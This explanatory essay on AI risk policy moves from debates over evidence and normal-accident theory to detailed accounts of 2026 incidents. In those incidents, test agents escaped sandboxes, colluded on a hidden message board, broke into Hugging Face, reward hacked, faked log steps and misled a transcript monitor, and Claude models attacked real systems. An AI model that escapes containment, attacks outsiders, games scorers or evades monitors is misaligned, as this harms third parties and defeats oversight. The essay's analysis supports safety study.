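In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both the letter and the veto, and reply that the available evidence depends on who is allowed to look for it and who has to report it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Companies therefore have good reason not to write the documents that a legislature may be waiting for as evidence.

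Casper and colleagues also warn against being reassured by a clean record. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those flights made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings. They then compare the letter about SB 1047 to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, both of which made similar demands for better evidence. This comparison is weaker than the argument about access, because it includes only cases where the danger turned out to be real. A fair sample would also include false alarms.

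The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 aims for process rules, including registration of advanced models with the government, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports, and protection for whistleblowers.

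SB 1047 included both kinds of requirement. Its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models was substantive, and critics could fairly ask how anyone would identify those models. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, relies mainly on disclosure.

Some people who want a high standard of evidence also want rules that would help supply it. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues, including Narayanan, argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They also called for a registry, evaluations, red-teaming, incident reporting and research into how much danger AI adds to what already exists. They wanted a blueprint of policy responses to different conditions, so that governments would know what to do if the evidence changed. Casper and colleagues object that these proposals are too vague for regulators to act on, and that five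 of the 17 had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose.

The two sides agree on many of the measures for gathering evidence, and disagree mostly about when a government may stop a release. Casper and colleagues probably underestimate the burden of the measures they list. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an independent risk assessment takes skilled people and access to the model, and could delay a release if the law required it beforehand. They answer that the leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments. They also respond to the fear that information will lead to stricter rules, arguing that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers that stricter rules were needed.

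### Precaution and provisional rules

The precautionary principle is an older answer to the problem of acting without proof. Its strong form forbids an activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this rules out every option, because inaction has risks too. For a medical AI model, the strong principle would forbid release, since the model might harm patients, and also forbid delay, since patients might die without it.

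Sunstein defends a narrower version of the precautionary principle for catastrophic harm. Under it, regulators may take special measures against a worst case even when they cannot reliably estimate its probability, but they must consider what the measures cost and what new dangers they create. This version could easily justify a few weeks of testing for a model that might copy itself out of its developer's reach. An indefinite ban would be much harder to justify because it would cost far more and might leave defenders without useful tools.

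Even the narrow version needs some way to exclude fantasies. Otherwise, governments would have to prepare for alien invasion, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example of a risk that rightly gets little attention. A threat model helps because researchers can test some of its steps separately, even if they cannot estimate the probability of the whole chain. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, likewise recommends that policymakers use tools for handling uncertainty that don't require a single probability.

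*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues for starting with imperfect rules and revising them. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. AI could go wrong in many more ways, and Karnofsky thinks mature risk management for it could easily take decades to develop. He doesn't want to stop AI development for that long or let it continue without safeguards.

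In an if-then commitment, a company names a capability it will test for and the protections it will add if a model has that capability. Karnofsky wants companies to treat these safety commitments like early products, adopting a rough version, finding out what is wrong with it and improving it. When Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024, it called it "exploratory". Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open.

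This is a sensible way to begin, but a company can also weaken a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Outsiders need to see the old version, the new one and the evidence that prompted the change. Like releasing a model in steps, the method fails if nobody can undo the first serious mistake.

### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change the sceptics' minds?

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that their actions were misaligned with their assigned tasks. Anthropic's models were involved in other incidents that summer.

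Narayanan and Kapoor revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026). They admit that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. In 2025 they wrote that automated detection of software flaws tends to favour defenders, but they now think AI could plausibly shift the advantage to attackers. They also now think the evidence justifies urgent action.

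They still do not think rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do and to invest in control, meaning safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. They think known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in but will need heavy investment to keep up with more capable agents. They also think the incidents support their expectation that problems will become visible early, since the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, because the public only knows about agents that somebody caught.

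Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, was still unconcerned about human extinction after the incidents, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test models, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. In a Paris lecture described in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said that large language models are very limited and will not lead to human-like intelligence. LeCun runs a company that is developing a different design. Even if he is right, the OpenAI models did not need human-like intelligence to break into another company.

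Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* accepts that AI brings real risks but stresses that every high-profile incident involved models under test, and compares the tests to flights that push a prototype aircraft to its limits. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released products with reasonable safeguards. This is a fair reason not to assume that customers' models will behave like the models in those incidents, but it doesn't justify waiting until external release to check them, because the models under test still reached another company's systems.

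Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute rejects the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control" and points to faulty reward functions and the limits of sandboxing, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. On her account the break-in would still be an accident, since nobody at OpenAI intended it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was far more alarmed by that summer's events. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he called uncontrolled AI an unprecedented threat and said that the agents' actions would have been crimes if a human had committed them.

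The incidents are strong evidence that capable models, with some of their safeguards off, will break out of a test environment and attack outsiders' systems to complete a task, and that a leading company can fail to stop them. They are much weaker evidence about the scale of harm to expect, because they didn't show whether such agents could stay hidden for months, resist a determined effort to shut them down or cause damage anywhere near a catastrophe. Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroid impacts to large ones because they understand how size relates to frequency. AI researchers now have a few small incidents to study, but they don't yet know how often a small incident would grow into a large one.

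## How could ordinary faults, or many systems together, cause a catastrophe?

In other industries, small faults have often grown into large accidents. AI systems could fail in the same way without deceiving anyone or resisting control.

In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI system advises the operators. A sensor sticks, and the system reports that a reactor is cooling when it is heating up. The operator has followed the system's advice for two years without trouble, so she follows it again and reduces the flow of coolant. Heat from the reactor feeds the next stage of the process, which begins to overheat too. When another instrument finally gives a conflicting reading, she has four minutes to work out which one is right. She might have saved the plant if she had had more time or trusted the system less.

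*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents in healthcare, transport and energy could cause physical harm if they misread a tool's output or act on a mistaken understanding of the system they are running.

### Are some accidents normal?

Something similar happened in 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators cut back the emergency water injection, as they had been trained to do. More than half of the core melted. The rest might have melted too, releasing a large amount of radioactivity, if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

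The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents from this case. In *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four separate failures at the plant, any one of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. He argues that such accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers and operators don't foresee. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so nobody can pause the process to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent dean or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand why it failed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow calls its accidents "normal" because they follow from its design, even if they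 are very rare.

Perrow concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems whose accidents could kill hundreds of people at once. He doubted that more safety equipment would be enough, because it adds complexity. For example, one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. They credited the low accident rates to good training and to habits such as worrying about small failures, distrusting simple explanations and deferring to experienced staff. If they are right, a well-run AI company could avoid most serious accidents.

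In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticized both schools. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners rarely crashed. He had also conceded that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by its accident record. The high-reliability researchers had mostly studied systems that were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, which gives them time to correct a mistake.

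Leveson and colleagues argue that engineers largely choose how complex and tightly coupled a system is, and often give up some efficiency for safety. Their view is the most useful of the three for AI. A company that lets an agent change live settings instantly has chosen tight coupling. It could instead delay each change by an hour or apply it to one region at a time.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

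Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

- **2003:** Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
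- **2005:** Engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They did not retest Power Peg afterwards.
- **July 2012:** Knight installed new code on its order-routing servers. The code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
- **August 1, 8:01 a.m.:** An internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned a Power Peg error. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.
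- **After 9:30 a.m.:** Power Peg, which customer orders had switched on at the eighth server, began trading. Without its counter, the old code went on sending orders after it had filled the originals.

Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion short. Its engineers made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg there too. The account that collected the stray trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Senior staff could see the positions growing on a monitoring tool that displayed no limits and raised no alarms.

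Perrow's theory explains part of the Knight accident. Three changes over nine years interacted in a way nobody foresaw, and the speed of trading left no time to think. But the SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident, which supports the high-reliability researchers' view. The case also counts against relying on liability alone, since Knight neglected a cheap precaution even though its own money was at stake.

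An AI agent in place of Power Peg would probably have been harder to diagnose. Power Peg made the same mistake every time, and investigators could trace it to particular pieces of code. According to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, an agent's failures can also arise from its changing internal state and from responses from its surroundings. Engineers might therefore struggle to reproduce the fault, let alone fix it in 45 minutes. An agent with access to several kinds of system could also do damage well beyond share trading.

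AI could also have helped, since an agent assigned to read the 97 emails might have spotted the problem before the market opened. An automatic cap on Knight's total position would have limited the loss whether the orders came from old code or an AI agent, because a cap works even when nobody knows what is wrong.

### Loss of control as a failure of supervision

Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any moment, but they had no clear rule for when to do so. STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, is used to find gaps of this kind between a controller and the process it supervises. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a person supervising a system that contains an AI. The person sends commands, such as an update or a shutdown, and receives information about what the system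 is doing. In this analysis, the person loses control whenever the system leaves the safe limits they are supposed to maintain, which includes much milder events than an AI escaping everyone's control.

A controller can omit a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one at the wrong time, or keep one in force for too long or too short a time. Knight's engineers failed to disconnect the router in time, and they gave a harmful command when they removed the working code. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues expect timing and duration to be especially hard to get right with AI, because it can act much faster than its human supervisors.

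They then look for reasons why a controller might make these errors. Some involve a model that deceives its supervisors, but many do not:

- The controller overestimates the AI and relies on it for work it cannot do.
- Conditions change, the AI copes badly, and monitoring misses the problem.
- Safety limits designed for an earlier model stay the same after an upgrade.
- Managers know that they should shut the system down, but their business depends on it.
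- A few years without accidents persuade a regulator to relax the rules, although the good record may have been luck.

One of their scenarios even involves a well-behaved AI that refuses a command because obeying would be dangerous. The refusal might prevent an accident, but the supervisor could no longer count on the AI to obey.

The study, following Leveson, warns that controls tend to decay over time, and that investigators often fix what set off an accident without addressing the decay. Knight had done this after losing nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly kept using data from a weekend test. It changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

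Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues wrote a set of prompts for safety engineers and tried them on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to search chats for bomb threats. They did not compare System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, with other methods. They also covered only one simple arrangement during normal operation, leaving out interacting agents and systems that improve themselves. Their study can help a developer decide where to look for hazards, but not judge how likely those hazards are.

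### Mistakes by the organisation

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophic risk and cites Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster as precedents. An AI company might accidentally leak a dangerous model, invest too little in safety research or suppress its own staff's concerns. Misconfigured tests in 2026 showed that one wrong setting may be enough to cause an accident.

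Hendrycks and colleagues list competition as a separate source of risk, but competition also makes organisational failures more likely. A company that fears a rival will release first has a reason to skip a slow test, much as Uber's engineers had a reason to switch off the emergency brake. Perrow similarly argues that pressure to produce multiplies the small failures that can interact.

He also explains why organisations often fail to learn from accidents. Investigators tend to blame the operator, because retraining one person is easier than redesigning a system. If Knight had merely disciplined the technician who missed a server, it would still have had no limits to stop the next faulty order. Investigators may also blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking how many other plants ran safely under the same conditions. To learn how dangerous it is to skip a test,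 researchers would need to know about the companies that skipped it and had no accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend audits, strong information security and several layers of defence. But extra layers help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Challenger's rocket joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed, but Leveson and colleagues recount that the first seal's failure led to the second's. Confidence in the second seal had also encouraged managers to launch in cold weather.

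### Copies that fail together

If one copy of an AI model writes code and another reviews it, the reviewer may overlook the same mistakes that the writer tends to make. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a model monoculture, in which agents share blind spots and so are worse at correcting each other.

Suppose ten hospitals in a city each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is one in 100 billion billion. If the hospitals all use the same model, and each failure comes from a faulty update that disables every copy, all ten fail together on 1% of days. Both cases average one hospital failure every ten days, but when all ten fail together, patients cannot go to another hospital. A developer who measured only the average failure rate would miss this difference.

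*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes common-mode failure, in which many systems share the same fault, from propagation, in which one failure causes the next. The CrowdStrike update caused a common-mode failure, since the same fault crashed millions of computers directly. Using different models helps against a shared fault, but stopping propagation requires barriers between systems.

### Agents that pass on errors

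An agent can accept another agent's wrong answer as a valid input and build on it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, the error can spread unnoticed and become more consequential at each step, partly because agents lose track of the overall goal and never check the result against it. *Looking Forward* (2025) compares these failures to cascading failures in power grids, and adds that an agent's poor choices can worsen weaknesses in the underlying software and hardware.

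*The CASE Framework* (2026) measures the danger by *k*, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If *k* stays constant and below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

With *k* at 0.5, one failure leads to an average total of two failures, including the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and at 0.99 it is 100. At 1 or above, a cascade can keep growing until it runs out of agents to affect. A company that gradually connects more of its agents might therefore notice little change until *k* is close to 1, when a few more connections could make cascades far larger.

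*The CASE Framework* recommends using different underlying models for critical tasks and dividing agents into isolated groups so that a cascading failure cannot spread beyond one group. It also recommends controlling what agents write to shared memory, because a false note there can mislead every agent that reads it. A group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone, so testing a single model before release could miss the problem.

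Different models can still end up behaving alike. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes agents that imitate each other until many follow the same harmful pattern, in a system so opaque that people take a long time to find the cause. Most alarmingly, Hendrycks and colleagues fear that if rival states automate warfare, an accident could escalate before any commander could intervene.

The evidence for large cascades among AI agents is still mostly theory and analogy. Knight's accident shows that an automated fault can affect outsiders within minutes, because the firm's stray orders moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%. But how far an AI failure would spread depends on how companies connect their agents, which they can still change.

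### Delegation that people cannot reverse

People can also lose control without a sudden failure. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its supervisors, from passive loss of control, in which people stop meaningfully supervising it.

Imagine that an electricity company first uses an AI system for advice, then lets it act with an engineer's approval. The advice is nearly always good, and after a few years the engineers approve hundreds of changes a day without reading them. After ten years, the last people who could run the grid by hand have retired. The company can still legally switch the system off, but doing so would black out a region. Jan Kulveit and colleagues call the equivalent process across a whole society gradual disempowerment.

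Testing AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to do, would offer little protection here. The electricity company's system passes every test because it works well. The danger comes from the loss of human skill, which tests of the system don't measure.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does not treat this outcome as inevitable. The company could keep staff who know how to run the grid, maintain an independent backup and regularly practise switching to it. Those precautions cost money every year and may seem wasteful while the AI performs well. A permanent loss of control across society is much more speculative, because people would have to lose every realistic way of regaining control.

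### AI research that outruns checking

AI systems already help develop their successors. AlphaEvolve, for example, combines a language model with automated testing to find better algorithms, including some for the infrastructure used in AI development. This kind of work could become dangerous if improvements arrive faster than anyone can check them, even without the often-discussed "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a much more capable one.

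Suppose a laboratory's agents produce a significant new version of a model every two weeks, and its one safety team needs six weeks to examine a version properly. If the laboratory starts using every version immediately, after a year it will have introduced 26 versions and finished checking eight. It could be using these versions internally long before any external release.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a delay in checking doesn't prove that a system is unsafe. The laboratory could wait for the results, existing restrictions might already cover the new abilities, and AI could speed up the checking too. But a laboratory that waits falls behind in a race, and a model that checks its own successor may pass on its blind spots. Automated research is best understood as making other kinds of accident more likely, since an unchecked version still has to do harm in some particular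 way.

### What would make the damage permanent?

Even severe disruptions usually end, and a catastrophe may require many conditions to be met. Perrow discusses the example of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The American government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly but weren't, because the wind, the nearby population or some other condition was different.

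Even more would have to go wrong for an AI accident to cause permanent damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a sequence in which a local failure spreads, attempts to contain it fail, people lose the ability to organise a response, and recovery becomes impossible. These failures can reinforce each other. For instance, a power cut may disable communications, which delays repair crews and prolongs the cut.

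An off switch would help only if people recognised the danger in time, could reach the systems responsible, and could stop them without causing something worse. Even then, shutting down an AI system does not undo what people and other machines have already done with its output.

Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, *a* the chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens, and *g* the chance of permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for example through gradual delegation. The total chance of permanent loss is then

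*c* × (1 − *a*) + *g*.

If *c* were 1% and *a* were 95%, catastrophes would contribute 0.05%, or one chance in 2,000. These figures are invented, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no estimates. But under this formula, gradual delegation seems to deserve more attention than such a slow process might attract, because it can lower *a* as well as raise *g*. People who have forgotten how to run a power grid without AI will find it much harder to restore one after a disaster. Backups can have a similar weakness, since a repair crew that relies on the failed network for its maps and instructions may be unable to start work.

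## What happens when a model pursues its task by harmful means?

Knight Capital's software repeated a single mistake until somebody stopped it. A capable AI agent can instead cause an accident by trying one way after another to finish its task and taking one that harms somebody. This can happen on an ordinary task from its developer, even if the agent has no hidden aim of its own.

### How training can reward cheating

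Developers train agents partly by having them practise tasks, scoring the results automatically and adjusting the model to make successful attempts more likely. The score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a good score in a way the developer did not intend.

In an August 2026 technical report, OpenAI describes a case from its own training. An agent had to recreate software without seeing the original, though it could try inputs on a hidden copy. It found a flaw in the set-up, got hold of the original and copied it exactly. The automatic grader rewarded the result, so training made that kind of cheating more likely.

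Tasks that nobody can complete honestly make the problem worse. Training favours cheating whenever a cheating attempt is more likely to earn the reward than an honest one. If the task is impossible, an honest attempt never earns the reward, so training favours even a trick that rarely works, unless the developer also rewards the model for giving up. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but its training runs are so large that some get through. In May 2026, for instance, it asked an agent to fill in a spreadsheet from online files that the agent could not open. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted to reach the internet by breaking through one of its few tools.

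Developers want some of this persistence, because hard problems take many attempts. But OpenAI found that the longer its models worked on a task, the more likely they were to try something they weren't allowed to do. Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

Anthropic also tested whether a habit of cheating could lead to attacks on outsiders. It ran eight ordinary Claude models in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, and none attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked it in 38% of runs. The margin of error is wide, from about 26% to 52%, and the researchers made the attack easy because they wanted to measure willingness, not skill. Still, the difference from the ordinary models is hard to explain unless learning to cheat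 had also made the model more willing to attack outsiders.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The real break-in began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. Researchers at several universities and the Max Planck Institute designed it (Willison, 2026). OpenAI wanted to measure the limits of its models' abilities, so it switched off the safeguards that block such work in its products. Most of the activity came from a research prototype, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to customers, also took part.

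- **May 2026:** During training, agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal service that supplied them with approved software. Some of them reached the internet, and late in the month an OpenAI team noticed.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing OpenAI's network. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- **July 4 to 7:** The agents overloaded the software service and it failed. OpenAI discovered that they had taken administrator control of it, shut it down, closed the gaps it had found and resumed testing.
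- **July 8:** Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the same service and got out onto the internet.
- **July 10 to 13:** Agents found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to break into the company's live systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.
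- **July 19 to 21:** Another alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It connected them with the attack on July 20, told Hugging Face and went public a day later.

According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had by then reported the attack to the police. The agents had run code on 41 of the company's servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its internal systems, and downloaded private data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

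OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report describes signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. In early July, the people in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

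### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' records. Two were from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

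OpenAI says the agents attacked another company to look for solutions to the test. METR's investigators think the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had figured out how to generate the correct answer for any task, but they believed a second check would look at how they had obtained it. They attacked the company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

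The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records that METR's investigators studied contained at least one faked step. All the faked steps they found were small trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, and they saw no sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the agents were bad at hiding. But the investigators could not rule out better-concealed cases, and a technique that fools a scorer might also fool a person who relies on the same records.

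The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and had no access to the main model. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

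OpenAI concluded that the models were misaligned in a rare situation that combined impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. Its figures support the importance of impossible tasks. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack out-of-bounds systems when it gave them the instructions and surrounding software from its products.

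The second finding is a good reason to expect less of this behaviour from released products, but the claim that the situation was rare is less convincing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases, across several leading companies, of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Long tasks, faulty instructions and teams of agents are also becoming normal in companies' use of AI.

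### Claude on the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It first looked through about 141,000 test runs and reported three incidents on July 30, then found a fourth in August. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

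The four incidents consisted of seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In every case, Anthropic asked a Claude model to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up by Anthropic and an outside partner had left a connection open. Nobody told the models which systems were off limits.

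Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company to install it. It needed an email address to open an account, so it searched for phone numbers, and for cryptocurrency to buy one, before it found a free email service. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a real security company's database.

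Early on, the model wrote that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then decided it was probably in a simulation and kept that view for the rest of the run. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% that way. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that a model reads evidence selectively in favour of what it is already doing.

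The researchers then reran the model from points in the original record with altered evidence. Just before it committed to the package, stronger signs of a real network led it to acknowledge that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still carried on outside its test environment in about 45% of reruns, with or without those signs. It abandoned that route every time only when told outright in a line of text that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of reruns.

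A reminder to stay within the task worked in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This is a concern for anyone who relies on written instructions, because a long task may run to thousands of steps.

The other models failed differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It identified the company as real but, on the assumption that the organisers had included it in the exercise, downloaded user data and deleted an account. In reruns, more evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of reruns in which the model accessed the company's site from about 69% to 23%, and a direct note from the operator cut it to zero.

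An internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. It stopped later, when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a set-up error kept the quit command from working. The model tried to quit seven more times and went on to break into an outsider's machine.

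A working way to quit might have prevented some of this. When Anthropic reran the internal model with permission to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model gave up every time within four steps of losing its target.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic's July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The company reasoned that it had told the models they were offline, that it was arguably reasonable for them to believe this, and that the newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised a real target. According to TechSpot, the company later called the incidents a "failure of operational security" and admitted that its models were not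 "perfectly aligned".

By September the July reasoning looked much weaker. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed when its only evidence was what Claude had said. The internal model's decision to stop also turned out to be lucky. In reruns from that moment, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have taken about 120 actions to reach a 50% chance of stopping. If its decisions were not independent, it might never have stopped.

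Mythos 5's reasoning could also have misled an automatic monitor. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which uses another Claude model to review transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and results, it flagged about half. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

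Anthropic could not find a single cause in training, but it now considers one of its decisions a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on some impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. In a later experiment, more training on such impossible tasks substantially reduced biased reasoning.

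Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the models. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an independent investigation of the incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic covers how AI is speeding up the company's research and is separate from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

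### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic recreated the conditions of the incidents in a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But Mythos 5's rate was unusually high, and both newer models did worse than the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%).

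These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did serious harm only when they had correctly described their surroundings as fake. But Mythos 5 had also described its surroundings as fake when it was on the real internet.

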